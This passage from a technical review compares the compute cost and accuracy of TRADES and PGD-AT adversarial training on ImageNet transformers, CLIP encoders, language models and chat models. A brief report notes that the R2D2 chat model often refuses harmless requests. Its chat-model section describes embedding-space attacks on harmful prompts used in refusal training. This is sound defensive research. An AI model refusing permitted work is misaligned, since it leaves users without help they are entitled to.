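Extra attack steps in pre-training did not improve robustness and lowered clean accuracy by about a point. In fine-tuning, going from one step to three raised robustness by 1.9 points. Without fine-tuning, the model pre-trained at 112 × 112 had a robust accuracy of only 39.3%. Using the same amount of computation to extend pre-training instead of fine-tuning gave much worse results. These appear to be single runs on one fairly small network, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

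The savings let Wang, Li and colleagues scale up the network, the dataset and the schedule. The compute column gives their own figures, which count operations differently from the FLOP counts used so far.

| Network | Largest dataset used | Images in pre-training | Compute (10¹⁹ operations) | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 256 million | 0.5 | 52.5% |
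| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 256 million | 1.7 | 54.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 68.2% |

ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet with about 13 million images. Switching to it added 1.4 points with no extra computation, so more varied data helped even when the number of images processed stayed fixed. Larger networks also needed more data. On ImageNet alone, ViT-H/14 took more than three times the computation of ViT-L/16 and was only 0.2 points more robust.

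LAION-400M and DataComp-1B are collections of web images with captions instead of class labels. For these, AdvXL uses the training task of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The network has to pick out each image's own caption from all the captions in the batch, and the attack changes the images to make this matching fail. Wang, Li and colleagues froze a text encoder that had already had ordinary training, so training updated only the image network.

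The final model, ViT-g/14, has just over a billion parameters. It trained in three stages:

1. 5.12 billion images at 84 × 84 pixels, with two attack steps
2. 38.4 million images at 224 × 224, with three steps
3. 6.4 million images at 336 × 336, with three steps

The one-billion-parameter model in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack, the latter 11.4 points above the Swin-L from Liu and colleagues. By the paper's own count, training the model took about 12 times as much computation as training that Swin-L. The paper estimates that without small images and weak attacks, it would have taken another 20 times as much. UCSC-VLAA's repository for the paper, which holds the code and trained weights, confirms that the model used two attack steps in pre-training instead of the default one.

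### What TRADES would have added to AdvXL

With AdvXL's default settings, TRADES would have increased computation by 80% in one-step pre-training and by 44% in three-step fine-tuning. The two stages used similar amounts of computation in the ViT-B/16 run in the first row of the scaling table, so TRADES would have increased that run's total by about 62%.

The largest run used two attack steps in pre-training, which lowers the percentage. Wang, Li and colleagues report its compute as $6.3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, which matches a count of K + 1 forward passes per image with each multiply-add pair counted as one operation. This figure has to be converted because the table uses 2K + 3 passes for PGD-AT and 2K + 7 for TRADES, and counts each pair as two FLOPs. On that basis, one forward pass through ViT-g/14 takes about 75 billion FLOPs at 84 × 84 pixels, 533 billion at 224 × 224 and 1,240 billion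 at 336 × 336. These figures exclude the frozen text encoder.

| Stage | K | PGD-AT | TRADES | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 × 84 pixels | 2 | 2.69 × 10²¹ | 4.22 × 10²¹ | 1.57 |
| 224 × 224 pixels | 3 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 1.44 |
| 336 × 336 pixels | 3 | 0.7 × 10²⁰ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 1.44 |
| Whole run | | 2.94 × 10²¹ | 4.59 × 10²¹ | 1.56 |

The difference is about $1.65 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs. That is more than Bartoldson and colleagues used for their entire record run on CIFAR-10.

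In the AdvXL results, tripling the pre-training schedule of ViT-L/16 on ImageNet-21K doubled the total computation and raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points. If returns follow the logarithm of compute, using 56% more computation for longer training would raise robust accuracy by roughly 1.4 points. TRADES would have to improve it by at least that much to be the better use of the computation. The scaling law gave a corresponding figure of about a quarter of a point for a ten-step run on CIFAR-10.

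This estimate is uncertain because it applies the slope from a single pair of runs on a smaller network to a much larger one. Still, TRADES usually gained one to two points in controlled comparisons on CIFAR-10, which is well above the break-even point for that dataset and close to the one for ImageNet. One research group could therefore have sensibly chosen TRADES on CIFAR-10 and another PGD-AT on ImageNet, even if TRADES improves robustness by the same amount on both datasets.

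### A second ImageNet model above 70%

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*. They scaled up both the network and the amount of synthetic data, whereas AdvXL had relied on images from the web. Earlier attempts to use synthetic data on ImageNet had brought only small improvements.

The half-point difference from AdvXL is too small to rank the two. Wang, Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 5,000 test images, the usual number for ImageNet. With that many images, an accuracy of 71% has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

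The loss used for this result is unconfirmed, and the paper's abstract names neither the loss nor the number of attack steps. Two of the paper's authors, Juntao Wu and Ke Wang, also worked on the CIFAR-10 transformers trained with ten-step TRADES, so TRADES is a reasonable guess. If so, one of the two most robust ImageNet models is an exception to the pattern.

The abstract also reports that the loss oscillated during training, which led to what it calls adversarial overfitting, and that the team found ways to reduce the problem. The oscillation alone isn't enough to tell whether the team used TRADES. Li and colleagues studied unstable TRADES runs, but a loss can oscillate for many other reasons, including a learning rate that is too high.

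### Why the objective changes with the dataset

Wang, Li and colleagues mention in passing that they chose PGD-AT because it is "renowned for its robust performance and computational efficiency". This suggests that compute influenced their choice, but doesn't prove it, because they are explaining which attack they use and don't compare PGD-AT with TRADES. Every other explanation below is an inference from how the runs were set up.

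Other ImageNet researchers have also tried to limit computation. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* warned in 2018 that training time grows with the number of attack steps, which makes training especially slow on ImageNet. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues replaced the attack with a penalty on large input gradients. They reached 52% robust accuracy, compared with 56% for three-step adversarial training, using 60% of the computation. Researchers willing to consider losing four points of robust accuracy to save 40% of the computation have little reason to add 44% for a gain that nobody has demonstrated on ImageNet.

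The smaller ε on ImageNet probably explains the short attacks. AdvXL's step size is 4/255, equal to its whole budget, so a single step can take a pixel from its original value to the edge of the permitted range. On CIFAR-10, with the usual step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, this takes four steps. A gradient also predicts the loss more accurately within a smaller range. Habit alone is unlikely to explain the difference in attack length, because Sven Gowal, who led the ten-step comparisons on CIFAR-10, later worked with Rebuffi and Croce on an ImageNet transformer that trained with two steps. None of this favours PGD-AT directly, but TRADES needs more compute relative to PGD-AT when attacks are short.

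Short attacks may also suit TRADES badly because the KL divergence has almost no gradient where the attack starts, so the first step depends heavily on random noise. The PGD-AT attack has a useful gradient from the start. This difference may partly explain why one-step TRADES did so badly on CIFAR-10. Increasing the cross-entropy on the label instead, as ATTA does, would avoid the problem and save one pass, leaving TRADES with 8 passes against 5.

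Memory is a weaker explanation for AdvXL. The stage at 84 × 84 pixels accounts for 91% of the computation, and the activations of ViT-g/14 take only about 0.08 GB per image at that size, by the formula of Korthikanti and colleagues, so holding a second set would be manageable. At 336 × 336 pixels, the activations take about 2.2 GB per image, and doubling that could force a smaller batch on each device, but this stage is short. Simple gradient accumulation would not work for the caption-matching task, however, because its loss is contrastive.

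Li and colleagues' TRADES runs failed more often on datasets with more classes, so the number of classes could matter. However, TRADES has worked well with 100 classes. The TRADES model from Wang, Pang and colleagues is first on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100, at 42.66%, and Wu, Song and colleagues reached 44.07% with TRADES and β = 5. It is not known whether TRADES remains stable with 1,000 classes, and a failed run at AdvXL's scale would be very expensive.

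ImageNet recipes also alter the training images and the network more heavily. AdvXL's recipe for labelled images uses CutMix and Mixup, which blend pictures and their labels. Both are compatible with TRADES in principle, since the divergence needs no label and the cross-entropy can use a blended one. Stochastic depth, also part of that recipe, is harder to combine with TRADES. If the clean and attacked images pass through different random subsets of layers, their predictions differ even without an attack, and TRADES penalises the network for that difference. Using the same random choices for both images avoids this but requires extra code.

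This suggests that inherited code explains both halves of the pattern. Wang, Pang and colleagues and Wu, Song and colleagues both state that they followed earlier CIFAR-10 pipelines, although neither gives this as a reason for using TRADES. Wang, Li and colleagues based their recipes on ordinary training of large transformers, and their code on TIMM, a general library of image models. PGD-AT requires a smaller change to such code because it only replaces each image with an attacked one, while TRADES also requires a second prediction and a new loss term.

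Dataset, ε, attack length, image size and code all differ between the two groups of runs, so more leaderboard data won't separate these explanations. A direct test would be to repeat AdvXL's ViT-B/16 baseline with TRADES. This would take about $3.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, just over 1% of the computation in the largest run, and would give the first estimate of what TRADES gains on ImageNet with short attacks.

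## Pretrained vision-language and language models

Adversarial fine-tuning can make a large pretrained model more robust, and a frozen copy of the original can supply the clean outputs for comparison. TRADES adds the computation of four forward passes to PGD-AT. Using the frozen copy can reduce this to one pass, or to none if its outputs are stored in advance. The accuracy results for TRADES on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to pretrained models, which are tested very differently.

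### TeCoA and FARE

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. To classify an image, a program embeds a short text such as "a photo of a cat" for each class and picks the class whose embedding is closest in direction to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training on those classes. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Robust CLIP* that attacks with a budget of 2/255 cut CLIP's average zero-shot accuracy on 13 datasets from 73.1% to zero.

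*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao et al., 2022) proposes TeCoA, a form of PGD-AT that fine-tunes the image encoder on attacked images, using cross-entropy on the similarities between each image and the text of the class names. The paper reports an average robustness gain of more than 31 points over CLIP on ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

FARE, the method in *Robust CLIP*, uses neither labels nor text. Let $\phi$ be the image encoder being trained and $\phi_{\text{org}}$ the original. The loss is

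$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(x') - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

In FARE, the attack looks for a perturbed image $x'$ whose embedding is as far as possible from the original model's embedding of the clean image, and training reduces that distance. Because $x'$ can be the clean image itself, the loss also limits how far the clean image's embedding can move, so FARE needs no separate term for clean images. TRADES needs one because its predictions on the clean and perturbed images can agree and still be wrong.

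Schlarmann and colleagues prove that small movements of the embedding also preserve zero-shot classification. If an embedding has length 10 and moves by 0.5, its cosine similarity with any text changes by at most 0.1.

The frozen encoder takes one forward pass per image and no backward pass, which gives FARE a total of 2K + 4. If training always uses the same crop of each image, computing the original embeddings once and storing them reduces the total to 2K + 3, the same as for TeCoA. For ImageNet, the embeddings would take up about 2 GB, at 768 16-bit numbers per image. The update holds only one set of activations.

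Storing the clean prediction would save TRADES only one pass, bringing its total to 2K + 6. FARE saves three more passes because its loss has no clean cross-entropy term.

Schlarmann and colleagues trained CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder with both methods for two epochs on ImageNet, using ten attack steps. They estimate the computation at about 0.2% of that used for CLIP's original training. Counting passes, with the text encoder left out, gives 0.16%. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack at 2/255 and at 4/255.

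| Method | ε in training | ImageNet | Average of 13 other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2%, 62.3%, 37.3% | 60.0%, 43.6%, 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2%, 46.1%, 16.6% | 67.0%, 43.1%, 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2%, 60.6%, 44.3% | 54.2%, 42.3%, 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4%, 52.4%, 33.3% | 61.1%, 45.9%, 32.4% |

TeCoA is far ahead on ImageNet, where it was trained with the labels. On the other datasets, FARE keeps about seven points more clean accuracy. When trained at 4/255, FARE is also at least as robust as TeCoA on those datasets, although its half-point lead under the stronger attack is too small to mean much with 1,000 test images per dataset.

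The robust encoders also work inside larger models. LLaVA-1.5 combines CLIP's image encoder with a language model of seven billion parameters. Replacing that encoder with one trained at 4/255, without retraining anything else, gave average clean scores on four captioning and question-answering tasks of 65.0 with FARE and 55.2 with TeCoA. Under attack at 4/255, the scores were 26.3 with FARE and 24.0 with TeCoA. The original CLIP encoder scored 76.2 on clean images and 1.0 under attack.

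The training recipe can matter more than the choice between these losses. Mao and colleagues trained the smaller ViT-B/32 with two attack steps for ten epochs at ε = 1/255. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained TeCoA on it with ten steps for two epochs, which raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 35.8% to 53.2%. They describe the two budgets as equal. The total number of attack steps is the same, but when weight updates are included, the original recipe takes 70 passes per image and the new one takes 46.

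### PMG-AFT

PMG-AFT keeps TeCoA's loss and adds two consistency terms. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, give all three terms equal weight:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x')\,\|\,f_{\text{org}}(x')\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x')\,\|\,f_\theta(x)\big).$$

The middle term compares the model with the original CLIP on the same attacked image. The last term compares the model's predictions on the attacked and clean images, as the TRADES penalty does, but in the opposite order.

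Here the frozen CLIP processes the attacked image, which is different every time, so its outputs can't be stored and computing them adds one forward pass. The clean image adds a forward pass and a full backward pass, bringing the total to 2K + 7, the same as for TRADES.

The reported times per epoch fit this count closely if the attack had two steps.

| Fine-tuning | Time per epoch | Relative time | Passes at K = 2 | Relative passes |
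|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 234 s | 1.00 | 3 | 1.00 |
| TeCoA | 551 s | 2.35 | 7 | 2.33 |
| PMG-AFT | 849 s | 3.63 | 11 | 3.67 |

The paper mentions both two-step and ten-step attacks for training. With ten steps, TeCoA should have taken 7.7 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, so the timed runs probably used two-step attacks.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 for ten epochs on Tiny ImageNet and tested it on that dataset and 15 others with ε = 1/255. They also added the terms one at a time, which shows what each pass contributes. They measured the robust accuracy in the table under a ten-step PGD attack.

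| Loss | Passes at K = 2 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 7 | 46.99% | 26.96% |
| With the frozen-model term | 8 | 58.28% | 28.44% |
| With both terms | 11 | 55.72% | 32.04% |

The single forward pass through the frozen model raised clean accuracy by 11.3 points and robust accuracy by 1.5. The TRADES-like term took three more passes and raised robust accuracy by another 3.6 points, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6. The tradeoff on CIFAR-10 was similar, with a smaller gain in robustness. PMG-AFT also led under AutoAttack, with 17.9% against 10.3% for TeCoA.

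Because these runs used the same number of attack steps, PMG-AFT used 57% more computation than TeCoA. With four steps, TeCoA would match it at 11 passes. At the speed reported for PMG-AFT, a ten-epoch run would take about two and a half hours on two RTX 3090 GPUs, so a small research group could run this comparison.

### Newer methods for CLIP

Later work supports the gain in clean accuracy but raises doubts about how well the robustness generalizes. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares eight methods after fine-tuning on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. With CLIP ViT-B/16, both FARE and PMG-AFT kept more clean accuracy than TeCoA on almost every dataset.

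*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) proposes AdvFLYP, which fine-tunes on attacked web images with their captions. PMG-AFT, which was fine-tuned on ImageNet, reached 39.4% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 31.2% for AdvFLYP. On four other test sets with ImageNet's classes but different kinds of pictures, AdvFLYP averaged 20.6% and PMG-AFT 19.7%. A method's ranking can therefore depend on how closely the test images resemble the fine-tuning data.

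Tuning is another source of uncertainty. *AGFT* (2026) notes that PMG-AFT was developed on a smaller dataset than ImageNet and that its default settings may not be the best for ImageNet, so the paper retunes the learning rate for its comparison. There is also no standard attack length. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) trains with two steps at 1/255, following TeCoA, and with ten steps at 2/255, following FARE.

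### Attacks on embeddings and hidden states

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so a gradient step can't change a token slightly the way it can change a pixel. Replacing a word may also change the meaning and make the label wrong. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds small perturbations to the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model's first layer assigns to the tokens. The paper points out that this attacker is stronger than one restricted to real text, because it can reach embeddings that don't match any word.

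Looking up embeddings takes almost no computation, so the number of passes is the same as for images. Other methods, such as the latent adversarial training of Casper and colleagues, perturb hidden states, which are the values passed between later layers.

An attack applied halfway through the network takes about half the computation, because each step runs only the second half. The extra work in TRADES also halves, because the clean and attacked inputs share all computation up to that point. If the program runs the shared half only once, then with ten steps PGD-AT would take 13.5 passes and TRADES 15.5, about 15% more.

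### FreeLB, SMART, ALUM and VILLA

These four methods use adversarial training mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs. Adversarial training usually lowers this accuracy in image classifiers but often raises it on language tasks.

FreeLB trains on attacked embeddings only. It keeps the weight gradients from every attack step, averages them and updates the weights once:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big)\Big].$$

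$X$ holds the token embeddings and $\delta_t$ is the perturbation after $t$ steps. Each step needs a forward pass and a full backward pass, so $K$ steps take as much compute as $3K$ forward passes. This equals the 9 passes of PGD-AT when $K = 3$ and exceeds them when $K$ is larger. The "free" in FreeLB refers to the weight gradients. Zhu and colleagues describe these as having almost no overhead, but in FLOPs they take about one forward pass per step.

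*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) adds a consistency term to the ordinary loss. This term sums the KL divergence in both directions, and the paper cites TRADES as an earlier use of the same kind of penalty. A second term keeps the model's predictions close to those of a running average of its earlier weights. With SMART's single attack step, the consistency loss takes 9 passes by the TRADES count, compared with 5 for PGD-AT, and the averaged model adds one more forward pass.

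The two papers give results for RoBERTa-large, a language model with 356 million parameters, on the GLUE collection of language tasks. The CoLA column shows a correlation score, and the other columns show accuracies.

| Training | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | QQP | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.2 | 94.7 | 86.6 | 92.2 | 68.0 |
| PGD-AT | 90.5 | 94.9 | 87.4 | 92.5 | 69.7 |
| FreeLB | 90.6 | 95.0 | 88.1 | 92.6 | 71.1 |
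| SMART | 91.1 | 95.6 | 92.0 | 92.4 | 70.6 |

Jiang and colleagues report that SMART beats FreeLB on six of eight tasks, but the result for one of the six, MRPC, is doubtful. Their table lists FreeLB's 91.4 as an F1 score, compared with 92.1 for SMART. Zhu and colleagues label the same 91.4 as accuracy, and SMART's accuracy was lower, at 89.2.

SMART differs from FreeLB in its averaged-model term as well as its consistency term. On the smaller BERT-base, removing the consistency term lowered MNLI accuracy from 85.6% to 84.8%, and removing the averaged-model term instead lowered it to 85.4%.

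Dropout is common when fine-tuning language models, and its randomness in each forward pass can interfere with both kinds of loss. Zhu and colleagues reused the same dropout mask in every attack step, which raised the median score on three tasks by 0.5 to 1.8 points, though individual runs varied by about a point. Reusing the mask is more important for a consistency loss, as with stochastic depth in TRADES.

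ALUM applies the consistency loss during pretraining. In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) trained BERT-base to fill in masked words for 500,000 ordinary steps, then 500,000 adversarial steps with one attack step each. They argue that consistency suits this task better than the label does, because the label is only one of several words that may fit a gap. They set the weight on the consistency term to 10 and report that pretraining benefited from a large weight.

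According to the ALUM paper, an adversarial step takes "approximately 1.5 times longer" than an ordinary one. But the paper also includes a model trained with ordinary steps for about the same time as ALUM, and it had 1.6 million steps. The second half of ALUM's training must therefore have taken about as long as 1.1 million ordinary steps, or about 2.2 times as long per step. Counting passes gives 8 for an adversarial step and 3 for an ordinary one, a ratio of 2.7, when the attack and the loss share a clean forward pass.

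This equal-time model makes ALUM one of the few fair tests of whether the extra computation is worthwhile. On SQuAD v1.1, a question-answering test, the standard model scored 88.5, the longer-trained model 89.6 and ALUM 90.8. On MNLI, their accuracies were 84.5%, 85.0% and 85.8%. ALUM improved both results more than ordinary training did in the same time. Liu and colleagues did not include an equal-time run that trained on attacked inputs alone, so these results can't be used to compare consistency losses with PGD-AT.

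VILLA, introduced by Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020) in *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*, uses both kinds of loss. It combines cross-entropy on clean inputs, cross-entropy on attacked inputs and a two-way KL divergence between its predictions on clean and attacked inputs. It attacks image features and word embeddings separately and accumulates weight gradients as FreeLB does. The paper's ablation on UNITER, a model that takes images and text together, comes closest to isolating the KL term. VQA tests question answering about images, and VCR tests commonsense reasoning about them.

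| Fine-tuning | UNITER-base, VQA | UNITER-base, VCR | UNITER-large, VQA | UNITER-large, VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.70 | 57.31 | 73.82 | 62.15 |
| FreeLB | 72.82 | 58.73 | 73.87 | 63.24 |
| VILLA | 73.29 | 59.30 | 74.32 | 63.99 |

VILLA scored 0.4 to 0.8 points higher than FreeLB, which Gan and colleagues attribute to the KL term. They say VILLA takes K times as much computation as ordinary training, and they usually set K to 3. Their published algorithm appears to need more, because each adversarial step computes losses for the clean input, the attacked image features and the attacked text. Three steps would therefore take 27 passes, nine times as many as ordinary training. To save time on the large model, they pretrained it normally for 425,000 training steps and adversarially for only the last 75,000.

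### Continuous attacks for chat models

Adversarial training for chat models mainly aims to stop harmful requests from succeeding when an attacker alters the prompt. R2D2, an earlier method, trained on altered text and needed a long search to find each alteration. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) replaced the search with ten gradient steps on the prompt's embeddings. R2D2 needed about 128 times as many combined forward and backward passes as the newer method for each attacked example, and 299 times as many for the whole training run. The difference in computation between TRADES and PGD-AT is tiny by comparison.

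They proposed two losses. CAT trains on the attacked prompt, making a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. Since a model could satisfy this by refusing everything, CAT also trains on ordinary conversations. CAPO uses the original model instead of the extra conversations. With $x'$ for the attacked prompt, $y$ for the refusal, $\hat y$ for the harmful answer and $f_0$ for the original model, it computes

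$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x')}{f_0(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x')}{f_0(\hat y\mid x)}$$

and minimises the squared distance between $h$ and a fixed positive target. A higher $h$ means that the model under attack prefers the refusal more strongly than the original model did without an attack. The fixed target stops training from pushing this preference ever higher.

The original model receives only the clean prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues found that giving it the attacked prompt made training unstable with a closely related loss. Using the clean prompt also saves computation, as in FARE, because $f_0(y\mid x)$ and $f_0(\hat y\mid x)$ never change. A program could compute both once for each training example and store them.

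They fine-tuned with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. This also reduces the extra computation that a TRADES-style loss needs compared with PGD-AT. The backward pass computes almost no weight gradients, so it takes about as much computation as one forward pass instead of two. With K attack steps, PGD-AT then takes about as much computation as 2K + 2 forward passes, and TRADES as much as 2K + 5. At ten steps, TRADES takes 14% more computation than PGD-AT, compared with 17% more when all the weights are trained.

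The tests covered models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Both losses made them much more robust to attacks that use real text, and in some cases no attack succeeded. Xhonneux and colleagues used only 40 harmful requests because the attacks take so much computation, so even when none of the 40 succeeded, the true success rate could still be around 7%. The R2D2 model often refused harmless requests, and the CAT and CAPO models did so much less often.

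### Memory for a large vocabulary

A consistency loss on a language model compares probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Take a batch of 8 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long, and a vocabulary of 100,000. The model outputs

$$8 \times 2{,}048 \times 100{,}000 \approx 1.64 \text{ billion}$$

scores, which take up 6.6 GB as 32-bit numbers. Their gradients take up as much again. PGD-AT therefore needs 13.1 GB for its outputs, while TRADES needs 26.2 GB, because it has clean and attacked scores. Running the two backward passes separately would lower this to 19.7 GB, since the program would still have to store one full prediction for comparison. Copies made while converting scores to probabilities could add several gigabytes more.

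A better remedy is to store the final hidden states and convert them into scores for 1,024 positions at a time. For a model with 4,096 values per token, the hidden states take up only 0.13 GB for each version of the input. The two sets of scores and their gradients then need 1.6 GB. The result is exact because the loss is a sum over positions. ALUM needs less memory even without this method because it predicts only the masked tokens, which make up between 5% and 25% of the text.

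A large vocabulary also makes it less practical to store a frozen model's clean predictions in advance. A frozen classifier's predictions for all of ImageNet would take about 2.6 GB as 16-bit numbers. For a language model with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the predictions at each token position would take 200 kB, so a billion positions would take 200 TB. Running the frozen model again is more practical, unless the loss needs only the probability of a given answer, as in CAPO.

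### Which results from image classifiers carry over

The pass count also applies to pretrained vision-language and language models because it depends only on the training procedure. It has to be adjusted for frozen copies, LoRA and attacks on hidden states, but the timings from Wang and colleagues suggest that it estimates computing cost at least as well for CLIP as for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

The gain of one to two points in robust accuracy is much less likely to carry over. It comes from networks trained and tested on the same ten classes, whereas the CLIP results depend heavily on how well robustness extends to new datasets. FARE and PMG-AFT also keep the model close to an original that already classifies well, but TRADES has no such original when it trains a network from scratch. The language methods also need different measures of success. For chat models, for example, the equivalent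 of lost clean accuracy is a refusal to answer a harmless question.
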